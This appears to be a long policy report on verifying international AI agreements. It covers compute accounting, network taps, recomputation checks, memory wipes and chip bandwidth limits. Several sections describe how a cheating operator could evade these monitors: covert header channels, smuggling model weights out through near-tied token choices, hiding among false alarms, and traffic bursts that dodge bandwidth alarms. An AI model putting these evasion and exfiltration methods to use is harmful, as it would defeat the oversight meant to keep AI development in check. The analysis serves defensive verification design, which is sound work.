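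Even "only inference" needs a definition. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power draw of data centres to see whether readings from an outside meter could be used to distinguish training from inference. Its "inference" site still had four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (further training of a finished model) in the background, which together accounted for a tenth of the peak power. The study therefore tested the claim "no large training run". An agreement may well need that claim, but a host that had promised "only inference" would be in breach every day it ran such a site. Reinforcement learning blurs the line further, because the model generates answers, which is inference, and the developer then uses those answers to adjust the model, which is training.

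The three claims that follow are Amodo's examples.

### "This compute ran only inference"

The verifier has to show that the declared work left the chips no capacity for undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart (2025) call this compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The verifier adds up the work it has checked and compares the total with what the chips could have done. To do this, it needs an inventory of the accelerators, logs the operator has already committed to, readings from network or power equipment, and recomputation of a random sample of the work.

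Chips rarely run at full speed, which makes the total uncertain. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, and one of their formulas is:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The verifier assumes a high utilisation so that a cheater can't hide work by running chips unusually efficiently. Suppose it assumes 50% and an honest operator manages only 40%. The declared work then appears to account for only 80% of the site's chip-hours. Sites that also train models have another gap to explain, because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run declared at 10²⁵ operations actually took 1.5 × 10²⁵. An honest operator would have to justify the difference, but a cheater could give the same explanation for undeclared work.

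The operator keeps customers' prompts and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) secret. The claim doesn't cover what the inference was for. A permitted model could plan a cyber attack, or write training data for a model elsewhere, and the claim would still be true. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that such coarse claims are insufficient for this reason. It calls for records detailed enough to identify every pass through a model, which would support many more rules but would also put far more sensitive data into the checking process.

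### "The model being served is the one that passed the tests"

When evaluators test a model, the operator gives the verifier a hash of its weights. The verifier later picks customer requests at random and checks whether the same weights produce the recorded answers. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper proposes using a secure enclave to check that the code and weights match, which could expose an operator that submitted a weaker model for testing.

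The hash has to cover the version customers use. Operators often store a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash and may change the model's behavior. The claim should also cover the software around the model, since extra tools can let the same weights do things the evaluators never saw.

The operator wants to keep the weights and requests secret, and the evaluators want to keep their questions secret. Baker and colleagues also consider code that swaps in a safer model whenever a question concerns safety, which a hash of one set of weights wouldn't reveal. Even a true claim is only as useful as the tests behind it, and MIRI says AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them.

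### "Training followed the agreed code and data"

Developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. The operator commits to each checkpoint. The verifier then picks neighbouring pairs at random and reruns the training between them with the declared code and data. The code and data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so the rerun needs a secure enclave or a neutral data centre.

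An operator could defeat this by joining the records of two different training runs and presenting them as one. Every stretch would rerun correctly except the one containing the join. If the record has 10,000 stretches and the verifier reruns 300, it has a 3% chance of rerunning that one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every stretch, such as checking for an abrupt jump in the weights. They also suggest a random starting point and data order that the verifier can confirm, and a test of whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it was most recently trained on. Researchers have tried these methods only in limited experiments, and nobody can fix the data order in advance when the model generates its own training data during training.

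A successful rerun shows that the training run used the declared data, but that data may still break the rules. Baker and colleagues give the example of an operator who could disguise prohibited biological sequences as something else. The verifier therefore needs to check the data's contents separately. A faithful record of one training run also doesn't rule out a second run on the same machines, so the verifier again needs compute accounting.

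### The data centre that nobody declared

All three claims can be true of a site while its owner trains a forbidden model elsewhere. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* concedes that the firm cannot verify what happens on undeclared machines that lack its equipment.

Nobody knows how much compute could be hidden, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) attempts a rough bound. It starts from figures by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because such sites need conspicuous cooling equipment. The 10-megawatt threshold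 is based on a single study, whose software missed every smaller facility in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

This limits the value of a very high score at a declared site. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of discovery. If the tools catch 99% of violations at declared sites but intelligence agencies would find only 30% of hidden ones, the arrangement catches about 30%, unless hiding a site is so expensive that the cheater would rather risk cheating at a declared one.

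### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction *f* of a site's work is undeclared, and the verifier checks *n* pieces of work chosen independently at random. One check misses the undeclared work with probability 1 − *f*, so all *n* miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one case is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the work is undeclared, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching some of it. If 0.1% is undeclared, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Cankaya, who uses the same formula, observes that the number of checks does not depend on the size of the site. That is true for a given fraction, but danger depends on the absolute amount of compute. One per cent is about a sixth of a chip at a site with 16 accelerators and 1,000 chips at a site with 100,000.

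The policy aim should therefore determine *f*. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that set ceilings on training of between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. A hypothetical site with 100,000 accelerators, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If the ceiling is 10²⁵, a cheater who spreads the work over the year can reach it with only 0.8% of the site's operations. About 380 checks spread over the year would give a 95% chance of detecting this. If the ceiling is 10²⁴, the same chance would require about 3,800 checks.

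A year is a long time to wait, though. With 300 checks a day, a verifier has a 26% chance of catching a 0.1% violation on the first day and needs ten days to reach 95%. Short violations are harder to catch. If an operator trains on 1% of its racks for eight hours, a third of 1% of that day's work is undeclared, and that day's 300 checks have a 63% chance of catching it.

These figures depend on several assumptions that a cheating operator would try to break:

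- **Every piece of work is in the pool.** If the verifier draws its samples from the operator's own list of jobs, it will never pick a job that the operator left off. It has to sample chip-hours or recorded network traffic instead.
- **The operator cannot predict the choice.** It must commit to its records before the verifier picks, or it can keep the sampled periods clean.
- **A check that lands on undeclared work recognises it.** If disguise makes half of such checks fail, the verifier needs 600 checks instead of 300.
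- **The checks are independent.** Suppose the undeclared work fills one rack in every hundred, and inspectors take 100 samples from each of three racks. They have done 300 checks, but their chance of success is 3%, because they have really sampled only three racks.

### The cost of false alarms

A check can also flag honest work, for example because of a faulty cable or a rounding difference between two chips. If this happens once in 1,000 checks, a verifier that makes 300 checks a day gets about 110 false alarms a year from an honest operator.

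A cheater can hide among these false alarms. An operator with 0.1% undeclared work triggers 0.3 real detections a day on top of 0.3 false alarms, so any single alarm is as likely to be false as real. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens when a cheater can plausibly blame a malfunction, and that an agreement would collapse if every bug counted as a treaty violation. Monthly totals still give some evidence of cheating, since the honest operator produces about 9 alarms, give or take 3, and the cheater about 18. But the verifier can use that difference only if it already knows the normal rate, and measuring that rate on honest work may be the most valuable thing a trial with a friendly host can do.

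Repeating a check after an alarm helps if a random error caused the alarm. Two independent errors in a row would occur once in a million checks, or about once in nine years. But if the checking software always misreads a certain kind of job, repeating the check will produce the same error. In that case, the parties need an agreed procedure for moving from a technical query to a closer inspection.

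A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret unless it specifies what it is measured over, such as a five-minute window or a whole run. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of training and inference, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs whose operator made no attempt to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window. A day has 288 such windows, so one meter would raise nearly three false alarms daily. When each run was judged over a whole day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, the detector caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise the researchers found. A verifier that applied this daily test at one site would get a false alarm about every three years. Because the data are all simulated, these results are more useful as an example of how to state a pass mark than as evidence that a real meter would meet it.

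### Errors that grow with the cluster

Some tools measure a quantity, such as a site's total compute, inferred from its power draw, and work could be hidden within their margin of error. A tool with a 10% error could miss the equivalent of 1.6 accelerators in a 16-accelerator trial, which hardly matters. If the same error affects every machine at a site with 100,000 accelerators, the tool could miss the equivalent of 10,000.

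If each server instead has its own independent random error, the errors partly cancel. A site with 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 eight-chip servers. If the typical error on one server is 10%, or 0.8 of a chip, the typical error for the whole site is 0.8 × √12,500, or about 89 chips, which is less than 0.1% of the site. An error of just 1% shared by all the servers would hide far more, at 1,000 chips.

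Two servers are too few to distinguish shared errors from independent ones. A 10% error on each server adds up to 1.6 chips if the error is shared, and typically to 1.1 if the errors are independent. Lucid Computing set a target of at most 10% error in estimating compute from power on a 16-chip testbed. The target would therefore need a further condition on shared error to be much use in predicting accuracy on a frontier cluster.

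An adversary can also turn random errors into shared ones by running every server in the way that makes its meter most misleading. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much work this could hide on Nvidia A100 chips. Random meter noise averages out over time, but uncertainty about the energy used per operation does not, because the operator controls the number format and the data. In the worst case, the power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity (the figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format). With the strictest extra conditions, including reruns of the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, that fraction would equal the capacity of 5,900 accelerators.

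### Setting the marks

A detection target of 95% is a convention. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the rule that a party that wants to stay undiscovered won't cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the party would lose ten times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, a detection probability just above 10% is enough. A secret training run might bring a lasting lead, so deterring one would require a far higher probability, and detection before the run finished.

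Cankaya expects hosts and governments to accept monitoring equipment that costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. More checks cost more, but checking only a sample keeps the total low. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 of these proofs a day for a fairly small language model. If there were no failures in a day, inspectors could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. He calculated this from one published speed measurement, and nobody has run such a fleet.

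The host will also want to limit what information leaves the building. If each check releases one yes-or-no answer, 300 checks a day release at most about 14 kilobytes a year, far too little to contain a frontier model's weights. A hostile verifier could still learn a particular secret by choosing its questions well, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the approved program restrict which questions the tests can include.

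An invented set of pass marks for "this compute ran only inference" might look like this:

| Quantity | Pass mark | How the trial tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 95% when 1% of a day's work is undeclared | Testers plant undeclared training jobs at random times |
| False-alarm rate | At most 1 in 1,000 checks | Testers check work they know to be honest |
| Time to detection | 24 hours | Testers compare each planted job's start with the first alarm |
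| Cost to the host | At most 1% of hardware cost and 1% of speed | The host runs the same jobs with and without the equipment |
| Information disclosed | One yes-or-no answer per check | The host copies and examines everything that leaves |

The trial must be long enough to show whether the system meets both marks. If testers plant ten jobs and the system catches all ten, they can be 95% confident only that its detection probability is above 74%. To show with the same confidence that the probability is above 95%, the system has to catch 59 out of 59. Showing that it meets the false-alarm mark takes about 3,000 checks on honest work with no alarms, or more checks if some alarms occur. At 300 checks and one planted job a day, a trial could test both marks in about two months.

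## Network taps and recomputation

A verifier that makes 300 random checks a day needs a way to do each one without reading the operator's secrets. The most developed proposal combines network taps with recomputation. A tap fingerprints all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. The verifier later picks a random sample of the work, and trusted machines rerun it to see whether they get the same data. Cankaya describes the complete system in a working paper that he circulated partly to get corrections from specialists. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies the tap in more detail.

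### From a customer's question to a verdict

Suppose a customer of the data centre in State A asks a chatbot a question. The question travels over the internet in packets, small blocks of data, each with a header that gives delivery details. A gateway decrypts the question and sends it through the tap to the servers. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer goes back through the same tap.

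Remote logins, file transfers and other customers' questions pass through the tap in the same stream, and the tap doesn't interpret any of it. It collects the packets into groups of an agreed size, computes a hash for each group and sends only the hashes to State B. These hashes are commitments computed from the traffic itself, so State B doesn't have to rely on the operator's logs.

The tap has to satisfy both sides, as the Trilateral Initiative's information barriers had to. Cankaya says that three decades of nuclear research produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips, so Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on any chip that both sides would have to trust. The hashes leave along an optical fibre with a splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together. Inspectors can check fused glass under a microscope, which they can't do with a modern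 processor. The splitter sends one copy of the light to State B and the other to the operator, who computes the same hashes from its own record and can confirm that nothing else left the building.

The operator might also hide messages in the packet headers. For example, the sender can freely choose each connection's port number. Using port 5000 for a 0 and port 5001 for a 1 transmits one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. To prevent this, the device overwrites such fields with random numbers. Neither side may pick these numbers alone, so each commits to a number, both reveal them, and the device combines the two. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.

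The operator keeps the traffic, or enough information to reproduce it, and a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which questions and answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would need to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, and that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site. They deliberately overestimate the volume by assuming that every token travels in its own 200-byte message. But the price excludes the servers, power and spare copies that a year-long archive would need.

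The two sides also have to agree on how many packets go into one hash. If a hash covered a single token in a predictable message, State B could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would prevent this. Very large groups would take too long to check, since a single hash that covered a month of traffic would require a month of computing.

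State B then picks at random as many hashes as its detection target requires. The operator must supply the traffic behind them, with the settings needed to repeat the computation. If it can't, or if the traffic doesn't produce the committed hash, it fails the check. State B may pick records that are months old and examine them with software that didn't exist when the tap made the hashes, so a cheater would have to defeat future tools as well as present ones.

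Harack proposed a neutral data centre for checks on sensitive data. Cankaya instead puts the checking machines inside the operator's building, so that customers' data and model weights never leave it, even in encrypted form. His design has at least three small clusters, each cut off from outside networks. The operator, State B and a third party each trust a different cluster. Every cluster receives the same data and reruns the work.

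Nobody needs to trust the accelerators that do the heavy computing. In each cluster, a small, simple device gives the accelerators the inputs but not the result that the operator recorded, then compares their output with that result. A tampered-with accelerator couldn't fake a match, because it wouldn't have the recorded result to copy.

The three clusters compare their verdicts before any information leaves. If they agree, State B receives a minimal result, such as the list of hashes that passed. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins. State B could still extract information by rigging its own machine to fail when it finds a particular secret. Each deliberate failure gives away one bit, so the parties need to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

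These checks cover only what crosses the boundary. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their tap prevents the export of a hidden computation's results but doesn't directly prevent the computation inside the cluster. State B would still need compute accounting to confirm that a site "ran only inference".

Taps on the cables inside the cluster could capture more, but even taps on every link between racks miss the traffic within a rack, as Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Monitoring is harder still if training is permitted. An inference site can have a separate boundary around each group of a few hundred accelerators, but the machines in a training run exchange so much data that one boundary may have to enclose the whole cluster.

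### Why an honest rerun gives different numbers

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and after the second 4 it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

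Accelerators keep more digits than this, but they add up long lists of numbers and divide the additions among many circuits that work in parallel. The order of the additions depends on the chip model, the software and how the chips share the work, all of which stay fixed while a service is running. It also depends on the batch size, the number of requests the chips process together, which changes constantly with demand. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers at different times of day.

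Most of these differences disappear when the model turns its numbers into a token. But occasionally two tokens have almost equal scores, and a rounding difference determines which one the model picks. After that, the two answers can diverge completely, because the model bases each new token on the ones before it. A verifier that only compared the texts would repeatedly flag honest operators.

### Telling noise from a changed model

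Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) propose a way around this in *DiFR* ("divergence from reference"). The verifier runs the declared model over the recorded answer instead of generating a new one. At each position, it works out which token the model would have produced after the same preceding text and how far the recorded token falls short of it. A near tie then affects the comparison at only one position.

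Language models usually choose at random among the likely tokens, so a cheater could blame chance for any odd choice. DiFR prevents this by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. An honest operator's tokens should then nearly always match the recomputed ones, apart from a few near ties, while a different model should produce more and larger mismatches.

In one test, the operator had secretly cut the precision of the model's weights to 4 bits each. With 300 tokens of output, DiFR separated this model from the declared one with an AUC above 0.999. This means that, given one altered and one honest output chosen at random, DiFR would rate the altered one as more suspicious over 999 times in 1,000. A second version of DiFR, which also records a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values, reached the same score with two tokens.

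Those results are strong, but they are for a fairly coarse change. Cankaya says the method suits changes that affect the numbers at least as much as reduced precision does, so a light retraining with a smaller effect might go undetected. A trial would also still have to measure the false-alarm rate on the host's own mix of chips and software, because an AUC score does not provide it.

DiFR's speed also conflicts with the safeguard of withholding the recorded result. The rerun is fast because the accelerator processes the whole recorded answer at once, but a rigged accelerator could use that answer to fabricate agreement. To prevent this, the verifier could compare internal values that the accelerator hasn't received, or feed in the tokens one at a time, which would be slower.

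### A model smuggled out in ordinary answers

Any tolerance for noise lets a cheating operator hide information in the output. Where two tokens are nearly tied, the operator can choose either without failing the check, and a sequence of such choices can spell out a message to an accomplice who poses as a customer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information could be hidden this way. Cankaya and colleagues use its results to derive a capacity of about 0.1 bits per token at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, which is less than 1/200 of what a token could carry without any check.

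The remainder is still a serious problem on a large site. With 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, it amounts to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes the whole site runs at full capacity and the cheater controls every output. If the cheater controlled only one answer in a hundred, the transfer would still take less than eight months. Other hidden channels carry far less data. For example, an operator that staged hardware failures at a normal rate could send about a thousand bits a day.

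Exact recomputation would close the gap, because the verifier wouldn't need any tolerance if a rerun reproduced every bit. Cankaya thinks operators can make this possible without much loss of speed. They would have to avoid calculations in which the order of additions depends on chance timing, and log the chip model, weights, division of work, software versions and batch sizes. A verifier could then imitate the original rounding in software, even on different hardware. His demonstration, which he had not optimised for speed, used Qwen3 4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters.

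The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released code that makes the results of one of its large production models independent of batch size. Cankaya and colleagues cite this as evidence that reproducible inference can work at scale, but they describe the loss of performance only as "supposedly" minimal.

Recomputation must reproduce the packets as well as the tokens. Ordinary operating systems split the same data into packets differently from one run to the next, which would change the hash. The operator must therefore store the traffic as sent or install special networking software. Exact reproduction is also difficult for zero-knowledge proofs, which could eventually replace the checking clusters. These proofs work with whole numbers, and Cankaya calls reproducing an accelerator's exact rounding inside one an open problem.

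### What engineers have built

The fingerprinting paper presents a design that Cankaya and colleagues simulated but did not build in hardware. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link, a kind common at the edge of a data centre. They say the design still needs empirical validation.

Cankaya and colleagues argue that the device would run fast enough, based on components that other engineers have tested separately. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch in 2020 to scrub headers and timing at 100 gigabits a second. Published circuit designs suggest that about an eighth of a $4,000 chip could hash 410 gigabits a second, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a site with 100,000 accelerators to need roughly 320. The German stock exchange has used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network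 traffic. None of these examples combines scrubbing and hashing in one device owned by two hostile parties. The fixed release schedule would also delay traffic by 10 to 100 milliseconds, which a chatbot's users might not notice but other customers could.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They say that a setup with one inference server, one tap and one verification server could represent a large site almost completely. That seems right for hashing and reruns, since a bigger site would use more of the same equipment. It seems less convincing for the traffic. Cankaya's working paper lists the composition of data-centre traffic as an open question, and his cost estimate holds only if total traffic is no more than about 100 times the traffic that customers generate.

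Amodo Design is building an H200 pilot that combines network taps and DiFR on real accelerators, so it should supply some of the missing measurements. Separate teams at the firm are working on packet hashing, tap design, power analysis and memory wipes.

Amodo has also graded the 17 pieces of engineering work that this approach needs. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for an inference-only tap, summarizes the grades. Its developers built it to fit *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a verified US–Chinese slowdown. The summary lists four pieces as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one, memory wipes, as uncertain. These add up to 18, so the summary either contains a miscount or lists one piece under two headings. Either way, no more than about a quarter of the work was active. Software alone can advance 11 of the 17 pieces, and the other six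 need hardware from the start.

| Part of the system | Measured so far | Estimated or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary device (Cankaya and colleagues) | Python simulation at 39 megabits a second | Hardware for links of 100 gigabits a second |
| Approximate recomputation (DiFR) | 4-bit weights recognised from 300 tokens, AUC above 0.999 | Use in Amodo's pilot |
| Exact recomputation (Cankaya) | Demonstration on a 4-billion-parameter model | Large models at practical speed |
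| Taps and DiFR together (Amodo Design) | No published results | Pilot on a rack of H200s |
| Memory wipes (Amodo) | Small computer wiped; 1-terabyte drive filled in about 95 minutes | 43 minutes for a large server without disks, over 24 hours with them |

Much of this evidence comes from a few people. Cankaya led the writing of the tap design, wrote the system overview and developed the exact-recomputation method that would close the largest leak. No independent engineers have published an attempt to break the whole system, although Lucid Computing plans to build recomputation prototypes and let a red team attack them in its partners' research clusters.

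### Wiping the memory

A hidden training run has to keep its half-finished model in the cluster's memory or on its disks until the operator can export it past the tap. A memory wipe would destroy that model. In a wipe, the operator overwrites all memory and disks, then reloads the permitted software and model through the tap, which records what comes in.

State B needs proof that the operator has wiped the machines. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments with proof of secure erasure. State B sends a short random seed, and the machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. State B then requests the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each reply. A machine that had kept something else in memory would lack some of the numbers and couldn't recalculate them in time, because each number depends on many earlier ones.

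The deadline determines how much calculation the method needs. Amodo assumes that a reply may take up to a millisecond, in which its processor can compute 40,900 hashes. It therefore arranges the numbers so that replacing a missing one takes at least 65,536 hashes. That is only 1.6 times as many, so an operator with a secretly faster processor might pass unless State B shortened the deadline. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) of memory as a single block would have taken 61 hours, because the machine has to calculate about 2,000 numbers for every one it stores. Amodo cut the time sharply by dividing the memory into blocks and filling them in parallel. It later corrected its first published timings, which had left out part of the security requirement.

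A millisecond is also long enough to fetch a number from another machine. Cankaya estimates that this takes one or two microseconds over a fast data-centre network, and he knows of no demonstration that a timing test over the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. The operator therefore has to wipe all the connected machines at once, or inspectors have to disconnect them first. Otherwise the operator could move the hidden model from one machine to the next during the wipe.

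Amodo first tried the technique on a Raspberry Pi 5, an inexpensive single-board computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. It then measured speeds on a server with H200 accelerators and scaled them up to estimate that the technique would take 43 minutes on one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system, excluding the tray's disks.

Disks are far slower. Amodo filled a 1-terabyte drive with an advertised writing speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 gibibytes, and filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take more than 24 hours to wipe. That figure is extrapolated from one drive, and newer drives, or writing to several at once, could shorten the time.

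These times determine how often a host would tolerate a wipe. To keep lost working time below 1%, the operator could run a 43-minute wipe every three days but a 24-hour wipe only every 100 days. With the 24-hour wipe, a hidden training run could continue for more than three months before losing its progress. Keeping the disks outside the boundary would help, and Amodo plans to study data-centre designs that separate storage from the computing trays.

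The wipe can't cover all of a machine's memory, because the machine needs a minimal operating system and drivers to carry it out. Amodo aims to leave less than 1 gibibyte unwiped, which is far too little to hold a frontier model. But if each of 12,500 servers at a large site kept that much, the total would be about 13 terabytes, enough for 13 copies of a 1-terabyte model. A cheater would have to split the model into thousands of pieces and reassemble it afterwards, which is awkward but not obviously impossible. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

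### Encrypted traffic, fast links and hidden cables

The simplest place for the tap is just behind the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic. Some operators also encrypt traffic inside the building, in which case the tap hashes the encrypted data and the operator keeps the keys so that the checking clusters can decrypt a sample later. An operator that chose its own keys could hide messages in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that both sides generate the keys jointly, in the same way as the random numbers for the packet headers.

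Speed is mainly a problem inside the cluster, where the links between accelerators carry far more data than the boundary does. A passive splitter is attractive there because it has no electronics to slow the traffic, but it diverts some of the light from the working connection. Amodo is studying whether the fastest links can still operate reliably with the remaining light. If they can't, internal taps will be slower to deploy and more expensive, and the scheme may have to rely on taps at the boundary alone. Limits on the data rate between groups of chips are a simpler alternative, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, though they reveal less about the work the chips are doing.

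Taps can't show whether every cable has one. A single undeclared fibre, or a radio transmitter in a server, would let the operator bypass the system. Cankaya proposes guarding against this with physical security: cameras or guards to record who enters and which machines they touch, sensors to detect radio and sound signals, and random inspections of cables and components. He leaves the secure installation of the equipment for later work, and how to power the taps safely is still an open question. Engineers can trace every cable on a single rack by hand, so a pilot of that size can't test how well guards and inspectors would manage in a building with thousands of racks.

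Cankaya thinks it is far more achievable to hold leaks through radio, power lines and similar channels below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, sending out a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a page of 3,000 characters would take 24 seconds. An operator could therefore run a forbidden model inside the cluster, have it work on a research problem for weeks and send out only the conclusions. The tap doesn't limit incoming hidden instructions, because customers can write anything in their questions. Detecting this kind of use would depend on accounting for what the chips were doing during those weeks.

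## Bandwidth limits, power readings and chip location

Some instruments are simpler than network taps and measure only how much data moves between chips, how much electricity the chips draw, or where they are. Of the eight proposed AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include limits on bandwidth or delay between chips, five include power monitoring to find hidden sites, and seven include a registry of chip locations.

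### Why training needs fast links

Developers train a large model by running many copies of it at once, each on different data. At each step, every copy uses its data to compute gradients, which indicate how to adjust the model's weights. The copies must combine their gradients before the next step, or their weights would diverge. During inference, the copies serve different customers and don't need to exchange data with each other.

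*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, needs over 100,000 times as much communication as serving it to customers. In training, each group of chips sends and receives a set of gradients at every step. At two bytes per parameter, a set is 1.34 terabytes, so if a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is about 270 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips serving the model might produce 720,000 tokens a second, which is 1.4 megabytes a second at two bytes per token.

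An interconnect limit allows fast links between chips only within a small group, called a pod, and keeps the links between pods slow. The aim is to make large-scale training prohibitively slow, for example 100 times slower than on fast links. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests pods of around a hundred chips, because large training runs usually use thousands.

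A pod can still train a model by itself. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100 chips do about 1.3 × 10²⁴ a year. They would need eight years to reach a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations, but less than ten months to reach one of 10²⁴. The right pod size therefore depends on the ceiling in the agreement.

### A test on four chips

In July 2026, Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin, supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI, published a test of a bandwidth limit. They used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, joined by a 100-gigabit link. Traffic between the servers averaged 1 to 3 gigabytes a second when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and a smaller model of a different design. It averaged about 10 kilobytes a second when they generated text with the larger Llama 2 70B.

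Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 megabyte a second, which is about 100 times what text inference used and at most a thousandth of what training used. Image generation came much closer to the limit, with peaks of 700 kilobytes a second at one image every two seconds. If the peaks grow in proportion to the rate of generation, one image a second would exceed the limit. A host that sells image generation would need a higher limit than one that serves text, and the two sides would have to negotiate it.

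Loading a model at a practical speed would also exceed the limit. At 1 megabyte a second, a 1-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to reach the chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading it first onto a server that the verifier trusts. The server would check the model and then send it to the chips at full speed.

They say the limit would stop a training run from finishing in a reasonable time, but they give no measured slowdown. A rough calculation from their figures supports this claim. One ordinary training run moved over 10 terabytes at about 2 gigabytes a second, which takes around 83 minutes. At 1 megabyte a second, the same transfer would take 116 days, about 2,000 times longer. The text inference they tested would hardly slow down.

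### Training that communicates less

The obvious way around the limit is to exchange gradients less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains alone for many steps and then combines its changes with those of the other groups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin had their two servers synchronise once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second that triggered the alarm.

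A hard limit without an alarm would have been less effective, because sending 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte a second takes only 28 hours. That is about 20 times as long as the ordinary run, while a limit is meant to cause a 100-fold slowdown.

The same limit hinders larger models much more. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, one exchange of gradients would take more than 15 days, while the 500 ten-second training steps between exchanges would take 83 minutes. The chips would spend nearly all their time waiting, and training would be about 270 times slower. An operator could shorten the wait by compressing the data or synchronising even less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't know how little traffic a dangerous training run would need, and they say that improvements in distributed training are a threat to the whole approach.

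Two common kinds of training may already fit under the bandwidth limit. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of generating answers, which each pod can do alone. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adjusts only a small set of added weights, so pods have less data to exchange. The experiments tested neither, and either one could make the claim "this compute ran only inference" false without producing unusual traffic.

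The prototype was also easy to deceive. Its monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, so an operator could send short bursts of data between readings until a second alarm went off at 2 gigabytes an hour. More seriously, the monitor was software on the operator's own machines, so the operator could change the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a serious version needs attestation that the monitor covers every link between the servers and that nobody has altered its reports.

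Amodo has built a prototype that sets the bandwidth limit at the level of a tray, one of the removable units that hold the chips in a rack. It uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this work a success but give no figures. Running the limit on these cards instead of the main computer makes it harder to tamper with, but the verifier still has to know what software the cards run and whether any cable bypasses them.

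These weaknesses matter less in a first trial with a willing host. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install simple software monitors in a couple of person-weeks, without buying equipment or seeing message contents.

### What electricity use reveals

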